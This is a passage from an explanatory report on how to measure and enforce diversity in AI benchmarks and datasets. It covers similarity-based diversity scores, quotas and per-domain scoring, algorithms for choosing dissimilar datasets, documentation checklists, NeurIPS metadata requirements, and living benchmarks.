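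Across the five sets, no Vendi Score had a rank correlation above 0.4 with AUC. A measure of how much the radiologists' written reports differ in meaning had a correlation of 0.8. This is weak evidence for the measure, because a random ordering of five sets would match at least that well about 7% of the time, and the five scores were identical to two decimal places. On the digits, two measures of text diversity had correlations of 0.52 and 0.58 with AUC, while the pixel and edge versions of the Vendi Score had slightly negative correlations.

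FID, which compares the features of the training images with those of a reference set, did better than the other image measures. The reference set was the test set, so FID measured how closely the training data matched the test data rather than how varied the training data were. A dataset builder can use FID only after choosing a reference set.

When asked what makes a collection of chest X-rays diverse, a radiology resident mainly pointed to the scanner, because manufacturers process images differently. Training on images from both scanners gave a much higher AUC than training on images from one, which seems to support this view. But the classifier trained on all the images had an AUC of only 0.636 on test images from the Philips scanner and 0.525 on test images from the other scanner.

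The overall figure is higher because 74 of the 77 test patients with a collapsed lung had been on the Philips scanner, although each scanner supplied about half of the images. A program that recognized only the scanner and rated every Philips image as more suspicious would reach an AUC of about 0.73. Sourget and colleagues found other signs that the classifier had learned this shortcut. Adding the second scanner made the data more varied in the way the resident had described, but it also let a classifier score better by recognizing the scanner, because the scanner was linked to the diagnosis. A builder who adds a source to a benchmark should therefore check how the correct answers are distributed within each source.

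### Whether a task needs the variety in its data

A varied dataset may still set a task that doesn't depend on its variety. *No Metric to Rule Them All* (Coupette, Wayland and colleagues, 2025) looked for this problem in 13 popular graph-learning datasets. Each graph contains the connections between its nodes and a description of each node, such as the type of atom in a molecule. A good test of graph learning should require both.

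The researchers altered one kind of information at a time. They removed all connections between nodes, connected every node to every other, or connected nodes at random, and they made similar changes to the descriptions. They then tuned 273 models on the original and altered versions. If a model does as well with random connections as with the real ones, the task doesn't require the real ones.

Only three datasets passed this test fully. In DD, a set of large chemical structures, models did better with random connections than with the original ones. In Enzymes, they did better with no connections.

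Coupette and colleagues also measured how varied each dataset's connections and descriptions were, without reference to any task. Two datasets built from Reddit discussions scored high on both but failed the performance test, so the researchers recommend keeping the data and finding a better-matched task. COLLAB, a set of scientific collaborations, passed the performance test but had little variety in its connections or descriptions, and the researchers recommend dropping it. Checking only performance or only variety would have missed one of these problems.

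### Noise and irrelevant items

Similarity measures don't distinguish useful differences from useless ones. If a similarity function rates 100 strings of random letters as unrelated, their Vendi Score is 100, the highest possible for 100 items. Friedman and Dieng acknowledge this problem and recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality. *Diversity You Can Actually Measure* (2026), a study of recorded demonstrations for training robots, found that varied subsets chosen by its method matched or beat the full data. But it also warns that strange recordings can skew a selection based only on diversity, and that such a method can't remove bad recordings.

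Coupette and colleagues avoid part of the problem by changing what counts as diverse. Their measure for graphs is

$$\Delta = 1 - |1 - 2\gamma|$$

where $\gamma$ runs from 0 when all nodes are in the same place to 1 when every node is equally far from every other. The result is 0 in both cases and highest halfway between them. A set of entirely unrelated items, which gets the top Vendi Score, therefore gets the lowest score here, because it has no structure for a model to learn. This makes sense for nodes within a graph. It would be an odd standard for a benchmark's questions, which don't need to resemble each other.

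An item can also be well made and different from the rest but still irrelevant. Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues studied this in *Finding the Right Balance* (2026), using systems that fetch documents to help a language model answer a question. One question required the Wikipedia articles on the 1925 Birthday Honours and George V. Choosing the five closest matches gave five articles on the Birthday Honours of different years. A common method for increasing variety replaced four of them with other articles, including ones on Edward VII and George Champagne, but still missed the one on George V.

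Increasing variety generally made the selected documents less relevant and lowered answer quality when the collection had few near-duplicates. It helped when the collection had many near-duplicates and the question required several pieces of evidence. These results are about retrieval, but benchmark builders face a comparable choice. Favouring dissimilar items removes repetition from a pool that contains hundreds of rewordings of one question, but in a pool with few near-duplicates, the most dissimilar items may be ones that don't belong.

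### Comparing a dataset with a target or a list

None of these measures accounts for the target population unless someone supplies it. The invented pool in the first section had 50% writing, 30% general knowledge, and 20% coding and mathematics, for an effective number of 2.8 domains. The selected benchmark, with about 71% coding and mathematics, had 2.2, so entropy fell as the selection rule skewed the mix. But a benchmark with 20% writing, 30% general knowledge, and 50% coding and mathematics would have the same entropy as the pool, although it would misrepresent what users do. To detect that, a builder has to compare the benchmark's shares with the pool's, domain by domain.

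Unlike the Vendi Score, coverage shows which categories on a reference list are missing from a benchmark. But it doesn't measure how much the items within a category differ, which the Vendi Score does. Friedman and Dieng illustrate this with two programs that generate images of three handwritten digits, which can form 1,000 combinations.

| Source of images | Combinations present | Effective number, from shares | Vendi Score |
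|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1,000 | 951 | 944 |
| PresGAN | 1,000 | 949 | 867 |
| Self-conditioned GAN | 1,000 | 921 | 747 |

All three sources have complete coverage. PresGAN's combinations are spread almost as evenly as the original's, but its lower Vendi Score shows a loss of diversity that this small difference in evenness doesn't explain.

Someone also has to choose the categories. O\*NET suits questions about American jobs, but a list of household tasks or of the world's legal systems would have different entries, and a benchmark could cover one list fully and another hardly at all. Some properties, such as formality, are matters of degree and don't divide neatly into categories. Using an embedding avoids the need for a list, but the developers' choice of data and training method still affects which items count as similar.

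The two approaches can work together, with a list to define the domains and a similarity measure to find repetition within each one. Friedman and Dieng prove a formula that separates the two. If items from different domains are entirely unrelated, the Vendi Score of the whole collection is

$$VS = e^{H}\prod_d VS_d^{\,b_d}$$

where $e^H$ is the effective number of domains and $VS_d$ is the score within domain $d$. Suppose a benchmark is half law and half coding. If each half has a score of 10, the total is 20. If the legal tasks score only 2 because most are rewordings of two questions, and the coding tasks score 50, the total is still 20. The separate scores would tell the builder to look for more legal tasks.

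## Ways to enforce diversity when building a benchmark

A diversity score can show that a benchmark's legal tasks mostly repeat each other, but builders still have to find better tasks or change how much each result counts. They can set quotas, reweight scores, use an algorithm to pick dissimilar datasets, publish the reasons for their choices, or keep adding new material. These remedies correct different errors, and several of them don't fix a skewed source pool. In this section, "domains" are the subjects or kinds of work that builders list before they select anything.

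### Setting quotas before filtering

Stratified sampling draws from each domain separately, and a quota fixes how many items each domain supplies. Builders can combine the two with a quality filter as follows:

1. State the target population and the share that each domain should have.
2. Sort every candidate into a domain.
3. Multiply each share by the planned size of the benchmark to get the quotas.
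4. Rank the candidates within each domain and fill its quota from the top.

Suppose a pool has 1,000 candidates, a filter scores each from 0 to 7, and the builders want 100 items in the same mix of domains as the pool. A global cut-off keeps every candidate that scores at least 6.

| Domain (invented figures) | Candidates | Kept by the global cut-off | Kept with quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 500 | 20 | 50 |
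| General knowledge | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Coding and mathematics | 200 | 50 | 20 |

Both methods produce 100 items from the same scores. The cut-off reduces writing from half the pool to a fifth of the benchmark, while the quotas keep it at half. To fill the writing quota, the builders have to accept 30 tasks that score below 6. This lowers the benchmark's quality only if a 5 means the same for a writing task as for a coding task. The two scores aren't equivalent under Li and colleagues' criteria for chatbot prompts, which favour technical requests.

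Quotas correct for unequal acceptance rates, provided the builders apply them before any filter removes all of a domain's candidates. They can also correct a skewed pool. If legal work's share of what users need is twice its share of the pool, the builders can double the legal quota, as long as the pool has enough legal candidates.

Stratifying helps even without a quality filter, because a small random sample can miss the target proportions by chance. If law makes up 5% of a large pool, a stratified draw of 100 items always includes five legal items, while a random draw has about a 12% chance of including two or fewer.

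Even with quotas, the mix of tasks within a domain can be skewed. If the filter scores technical prompts higher, the 50 top-scoring writing tasks may be mostly manuals and reports, with no poems or speeches. The builders could divide writing into narrower categories or judge writing tasks by a different quality rule.

Quotas can also let in faulty items where experts are scarce. Suppose a fifth of the candidate items in every domain have wrong official answers, and reviewers catch 90% of these in mathematics but only half in maritime law, because few of them know the subject. Out of 100 candidates, mathematics ends up with 80 sound items and 2 faulty ones, an error rate of 2.4%. Maritime law ends up with 80 sound items and 10 faulty ones, an error rate of 11%, so a perfect model would score about 89% there. A builder might do better to leave the quota unfilled and report the shortfall than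 to fill it with items that nobody could check.

### Scoring each domain separately

Builders can change how they report results from an existing benchmark without changing its items. They score each domain separately, publish each score with the number of items behind it, and then combine the scores using stated weights. This corrects a mismatch between the benchmark's mix of domains and the target population's. Readers with different needs can apply their own weights.

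*Measuring what Matters* recommends in its checklist that builders identify whether the ability they are testing has components and, if so, measure each one separately. It accepts that a combined score can be useful when no single measure is adequate.

Publishing the scores also shows how much a ranking depends on the weights. In the invented example from the first section, Model A scored 80 in writing, 70 in general knowledge and 60 in coding and mathematics, while Model B scored 60, 65 and 80. If general knowledge keeps its weight of 30%, A leads when writing's weight is above about 31%. That threshold is more useful to readers than either model's total, because they can judge whether writing makes up more or less than that share of their own work.

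Weights can't make a small sample precise. If domain $d$ has weight $w_d$, accuracy $p_d$ and $n_d$ items, the approximate 95% margin of error of the weighted score is

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\sum_d w_d^2\,\frac{p_d(1-p_d)}{n_d}}$$

The formula squares each domain's weight, so a domain with a large weight and few items can account for most of the uncertainty. The table applies the formula to Model A, with weights of 50% for writing, 30% for general knowledge and 20% for coding and mathematics. The benchmark has 150 knowledge items and 600 coding and mathematics items, and only the number of writing items varies.

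| Writing items | Effect of one writing item on the total | Margin of error of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.125 points | ±3.0 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | ±4.6 points |
| 10 | 5 points | ±12.6 points |

With only 10 writing items, the 760-item benchmark's weighted score is about as precise as an unweighted score from 39 items. One lucky answer adds 5 points to the total if the task is writing, but 0.03 if it is coding. The margin of error is wider than A's 7.5-point lead over B with these weights, so the ranking could easily be due to chance.

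Better statistics can help a little. NIST tested generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the abilities of language models and the difficulty of questions together, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. In many cases, this method quantified the uncertainty more precisely than the usual techniques. But builders can't use such methods to estimate how a model would do on kinds of writing that the 10 items don't include.

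### Choosing dissimilar datasets with an algorithm

Quotas require a list of domains. When no good list exists, or when each item is a whole dataset and every extra one takes computing time, an algorithm can select a small, varied subset instead. This corrects for repetition, such as ten nearly identical datasets that each count as much as the only dataset of another kind.

Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, compared several such methods. One of them, farthest-first traversal, works like this:

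1. Describe each dataset with a list of numbers, such as its size and the balance of its categories, and put the numbers on a common scale.
2. Start with the dataset farthest from the average of them all.
3. For every dataset not yet selected, find the distance to the nearest selected one.
4. Add the dataset for which that distance is largest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the subset is big enough.

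For example, suppose six datasets have a single feature, with values 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 15. The average is 6.5, so the method starts with 15. It then adds 0, which is farthest from 15, and then 10, which is 5 away from the nearest selected value.

K-means clustering instead divides the datasets into a set number of groups and selects the one closest to the centre of each. With two groups, it would select 1 and 11, whereas farthest-first would select 0 and 15. K-means therefore selects more typical datasets than farthest-first, which selects extreme ones. If the value of 15 came from a corrupted file, farthest-first would select that file before any other, so builders need to remove bad datasets beforehand.

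Optimal design, an older idea from statistics, treats the features as predictors in a regression and picks the datasets that would make its estimates most precise. If $X_S$ is the table of features for a subset $S$ and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the information in the subset is

$$I(S) = X_S^{\top}X_S + \lambda I$$

where the $I$ on the right is the identity matrix. A-optimality minimizes the total variance of the estimates, which is the trace of $I(S)^{-1}$. D-optimality maximizes $\log\det I(S)$. Checking every possible subset would take too long, so Gusev and Zaytsev added one dataset at a time and then tried swapping some of them.

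### How well the algorithms preserved rankings

Gusev and Zaytsev tested whether a small subset of datasets ranks models in the same order as a full benchmark. They used published results for 112 time-series datasets, 57 text tasks and 30 recommender-system datasets. In each of 200 trials, they drew 80% of the datasets at random, used each selection method to choose 2 to 20 of those, and compared the resulting ranking with the one from the full collection. The methods used features of the datasets but not the scores of the models being ranked.

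The table shows rank correlations averaged over subset sizes, worked out from the areas under the curve that the paper reports.

| Collection | Models | Random | Farthest-first | K-means | D-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 35 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Text | 31 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Recommenders | 9 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The paper's best method reached a correlation of 0.95 with only five time-series datasets, which would save a great deal of computing. But random subsets also did well, so the algorithm accounts for only part of this result. A cautious builder would also want more than five datasets. For the median combination of method and features, five were enough to reach a correlation of 0.90 on average, but it took 11 to reach 0.90 even at the unfavourable end of the 95% interval.

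For recommenders, the paper's abstract describes the improvement over random selection as small and typically statistically insignificant. The test results are a little more mixed. Random selection gave the best rank correlation, while k-means significantly reduced the error in models' average ranks, but only from about 0.53 places to 0.48, a difference few readers would care about. There was also less room to improve, since each trial had only 24 recommender datasets to choose from and the largest subsets used 20 of them.

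Even where the gains are clearer, the comparison somewhat favors the algorithms, because each method appears with whichever description of the datasets worked best for it. Someone building a new benchmark wouldn't know which description that was. The p-values are extremely small, some below $10^{-29}$, but the 200 trials reuse the same datasets. They therefore show only that a difference holds across reshufflings of one collection, and it might not appear in another.

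A subset can also preserve the overall order of the models but fail to rank the best one first. Gusev and Zaytsev measure this with the mean reciprocal rank, where a ranking normally scores 1 if the true best model comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. On the text tasks, the score averaged about 0.44 for the version of farthest-first in the table and 0.64 for random subsets. K-means scored 0.69, so it might be a better choice for someone who mainly wants to know which model is best.

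How well farthest-first selection works depends largely on whether the features reflect what makes models succeed or fail. The researchers tested this with simulated data. When the features matched the hidden differences between datasets, farthest-first raised the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.97. When noise obscured those differences, the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.88 for random selection. The same may have happened with the recommenders, because the features described only the table of users and products.

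The paper also offers a theoretical guarantee. If performance varies smoothly with the features, an upper limit on the prediction error falls as farthest-first adds datasets. The proof uses a limit on $r_t$, the greatest distance from any unselected dataset to its nearest selected one:

$$r_t \le \frac{2\Delta}{t^{1/p}-1}$$

Here $t$ is the number of selected datasets, $p$ is the number of features, and $\Delta$ is the largest distance between any two datasets. No distance can exceed $\Delta$, so the limit is informative only when $t$ is greater than $3^p$. That means more than 9 datasets with two features, and more than 387 million with the 18 features used for recommenders, so the evidence for the method must come from the experiments.

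### Why a skewed pool stays skewed

All these results measure success by agreement with the ranking from the full pool. In the earlier example of a pool with 80% small tables, a perfect subset by this standard would reproduce the same misleading ranking with fewer datasets.

Farthest-first might help in such a pool. It ignores how many datasets resemble each other, so it would tend to pick a few small tables and a few large ones instead of reproducing the four-to-one ratio. But the evaluation would count any resulting change in the ranking as an error. A builder who wants to correct a pool needs a different basis for comparison, such as results on a separate set of datasets that users have supplied.

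*Are All the Datasets in Benchmark Necessary?* (Xiao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) compared 36 systems on nine datasets and found that several established datasets did little to separate the best systems, while some less used ones separated them well. This is a good reason to look beyond the popular datasets, but choosing datasets this way doesn't guarantee diversity, since the ones that separate today's models could all come from one field.

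### Checklists for builders

Documentation corrects a different kind of error, which is a reader's mistaken belief that a benchmark covers more than it does. The checklist in *Measuring what Matters* asks builders to specify the scope of the ability they test and acknowledge what they exclude. Three of its items concern the sample:

- Use a sampling strategy that makes the items representative of the whole range of tasks.
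- Verify the quality and relevance of every item, especially in large or automatically generated datasets.
- Include items that test known weaknesses of language models, such as sensitivity to rewording.

The paper advises builders to publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain each item they skip. This is voluntary, and benchmarks aren't expected to satisfy every item. The explanations are probably the most useful part, because a reader learns much more from "we had no access to legal experts" than from an unticked box.

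In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues drew up 46 criteria from the literature and interviews, then used them to grade 24 benchmarks built by others. Each benchmark got a score from 0 to 15 on every criterion that applied. The criterion for representativeness requires, for full marks, a detailed account of the sampling procedure, figures for how much of the population the data covers, and a discussion of biases and limits.

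This rewards an honest description of the data, even if the data are narrow. A benchmark containing only contract law could earn 15 points by documenting its narrowness thoroughly. The criteria within each stage of a benchmark's life also have equal weight, so representativeness counts no more than comments in the code. Reuel and colleagues' shorter checklist for builders omits representativeness, although it covers limitations and data collection.

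The grades show that popularity is a poor guide to quality by these criteria. MMLU came last with an average of 5.5, and GPQA scored 11.0. Reuel and colleagues describe their assessment as a minimum standard that can't establish whether a benchmark suits a particular use.

### Which rules are binding

The clearest binding rule comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026), announced in May, requires every submission that contributes a dataset to include "Responsible AI" metadata. Submitters put this information in a Croissant file, a standard description of a dataset that software can read.

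The required fields cover much of what a reader needs to judge selection bias. NeurIPS's hosting guidelines require authors to describe gaps in the data's distribution, underrepresented populations, and any known or suspected selection bias. Authors must also say which real-world concept the data is meant to measure, give evidence that it does so, and list the uses for which they have and haven't validated it. Leaving the fields out "may constitute grounds for rejection". Under the NeurIPS call for papers, authors should also explain what claims their contribution supports and under what assumptions.

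This rule requires authors to disclose a skew but not to remove it, so an author can report that 90% of the questions come from American exams and still comply. The rule also applies only to submissions to this track, so a company that releases a benchmark on its own website can ignore it.

According to NeurIPS's reviewer guidelines, the organizers ran compliance checks and rejected submissions that clearly lacked a valid Croissant file. An automated report then checks whether the metadata fields are present, and reviewers have to judge whether the metadata is adequate. For new benchmarks, reviewers also assess how rigorously the authors selected the items. The guidelines don't say how many submissions failed.

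Reuel and colleagues found that almost none of the 24 benchmarks they studied included standardized metadata, so requiring it could make a large difference. NeurIPS later surveyed 851 authors and 155 reviewers about its 2025 hosting and metadata requirements. That survey predates the compulsory statements about bias and validity, so it can't show whether authors fill them in truthfully. To find out, someone would have to compare a sample of the statements with the datasets.

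Government guidance is mostly voluntary or does not cover how to build benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* contains draft practices for voluntary adoption and was open for comment until March 31, 2026. Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes how evaluators should build their own evaluations and how to interpret the results.

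China has something closer to a coverage rule, although it concerns the safety of AI services rather than the design of benchmarks. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 types of risk. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must contain none of them, and the rules for labelling safety data should cover every type. The standard is recommended, as the "GB/T" in its number indicates, but it supports the official registration of public AI services. The editors of the English translation consider it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

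If a benchmark covers a list of categories but has only one overall pass mark, a system can pass while failing entire categories. Suppose a test had equal numbers of questions on all 31 types and no minimum score for each. A service could get every question on three types wrong, answer the rest correctly, and still pass with 90.3%.

### Benchmarks that keep accepting datasets

A living benchmark accepts new datasets after its release. This can correct gaps that the original builders didn't notice or couldn't fill, and it lets people from neglected fields propose their own data. The maintainers would need to do the following:

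1. Publish the admission rules and the target share of each domain.
2. Accept proposals from anyone.
3. Check every proposal against every rule, and record all the results.
4. Publish the decision, the reasons and the domain, including for rejected datasets.
5. Release numbered versions on fixed dates and test current models again on each one.

Publishing the rejected datasets and the reasons for rejecting them makes selection bias visible. Suppose the maintainers receive 200 tables from finance and 50 from medicine, and accept 80 and 5. Readers can then see that the acceptance rate is 40% for finance and 10% for medicine. If 30 of the 45 rejected medical tables failed only the licence rule, dropping that rule would raise medicine's rate to 70%. The maintainers could look for another way to distribute medical data, as the BeyondArena team did for competition data.

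This calculation requires a full record, which TabArena's curators didn't keep. Checking every rule takes longer, particularly for a dataset that is obviously unsuitable.

Open submission can also make a benchmark less diverse. Programmers have more time and motivation to contribute to AI benchmarks than nurses do. Quotas limit this imbalance. A company might also propose datasets on which its own model does well. To prevent this, maintainers could ask contributors to declare conflicts of interest, and could decide whether to accept each dataset before running any models on it.

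Scores from different versions of a benchmark aren't directly comparable. Reuel and colleagues list this as a drawback of benchmarks that change, but they also list an advantage, which is that models take longer to exhaust them or learn their answers. They recommend marking even small corrections with a version number. If a model's score falls from 72% to 68% between versions, readers need to know whether the test became harder or the share of medical questions grew. Researchers can find out by running the old models again, but this costs money and becomes impossible once a company withdraws a model.

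### One broad benchmark or several specialised ones

The more categories a benchmark scores separately, the more items it needs. If each score takes about 323 items for a margin of 5 points, as calculated earlier, ten subjects would take 3,230 items, and the same subjects in five languages would take 16,150. Experts have to write or check every item, so most teams will settle for wider margins or fewer categories.

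Builders also have to decide what share of the benchmark each domain gets, and the shares can differ depending on whether they are based on employment, usage or potential harm. Builders can at least state the shares they chose, explain why, and show whether the ranking of models stays the same under a reasonable alternative.

Requiring expert reviewers in every domain may narrow who can build benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues warn that their criterion on expert involvement could be harder to meet for researchers with fewer resources and connections, including those from underrepresented communities. A less diverse group of people might then choose the items, even if those items cover more fields.

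These drawbacks are a strong argument for building several benchmarks that openly specialise. A medical benchmark can use medical reviewers, a scoring method that suits clinical work, and enough items to be precise. At 70% accuracy, 1,000 medical items give a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, while the 50 that might fit into a general benchmark of the same size give 12.7. A benchmark labelled as medical is also less likely to mislead than one labelled as a test of general intelligence. Raji and colleagues similarly urged builders to target concrete tasks, and Reuel and colleagues note that benchmarks of broad concepts often have problems with real-world relevance and reliable testing.

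Specialisation doesn't guarantee that anyone will cover the neglected fields. The 43 agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined came from many separate projects, but together covered only 13 of 23 job families. Developers can also report only the specialised benchmarks on which they do well, which is harder to do with a single suite. A public index of both covered and empty domains would help fill these gaps and make missing results easier to spot.

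A broad benchmark is still useful for a quick first comparison, especially if its builders publish the score and number of items for each domain. But a hospital that has narrowed its choice to two models would learn more from 1,000 carefully checked medical items than from a larger test in which medicine has a proportional share.
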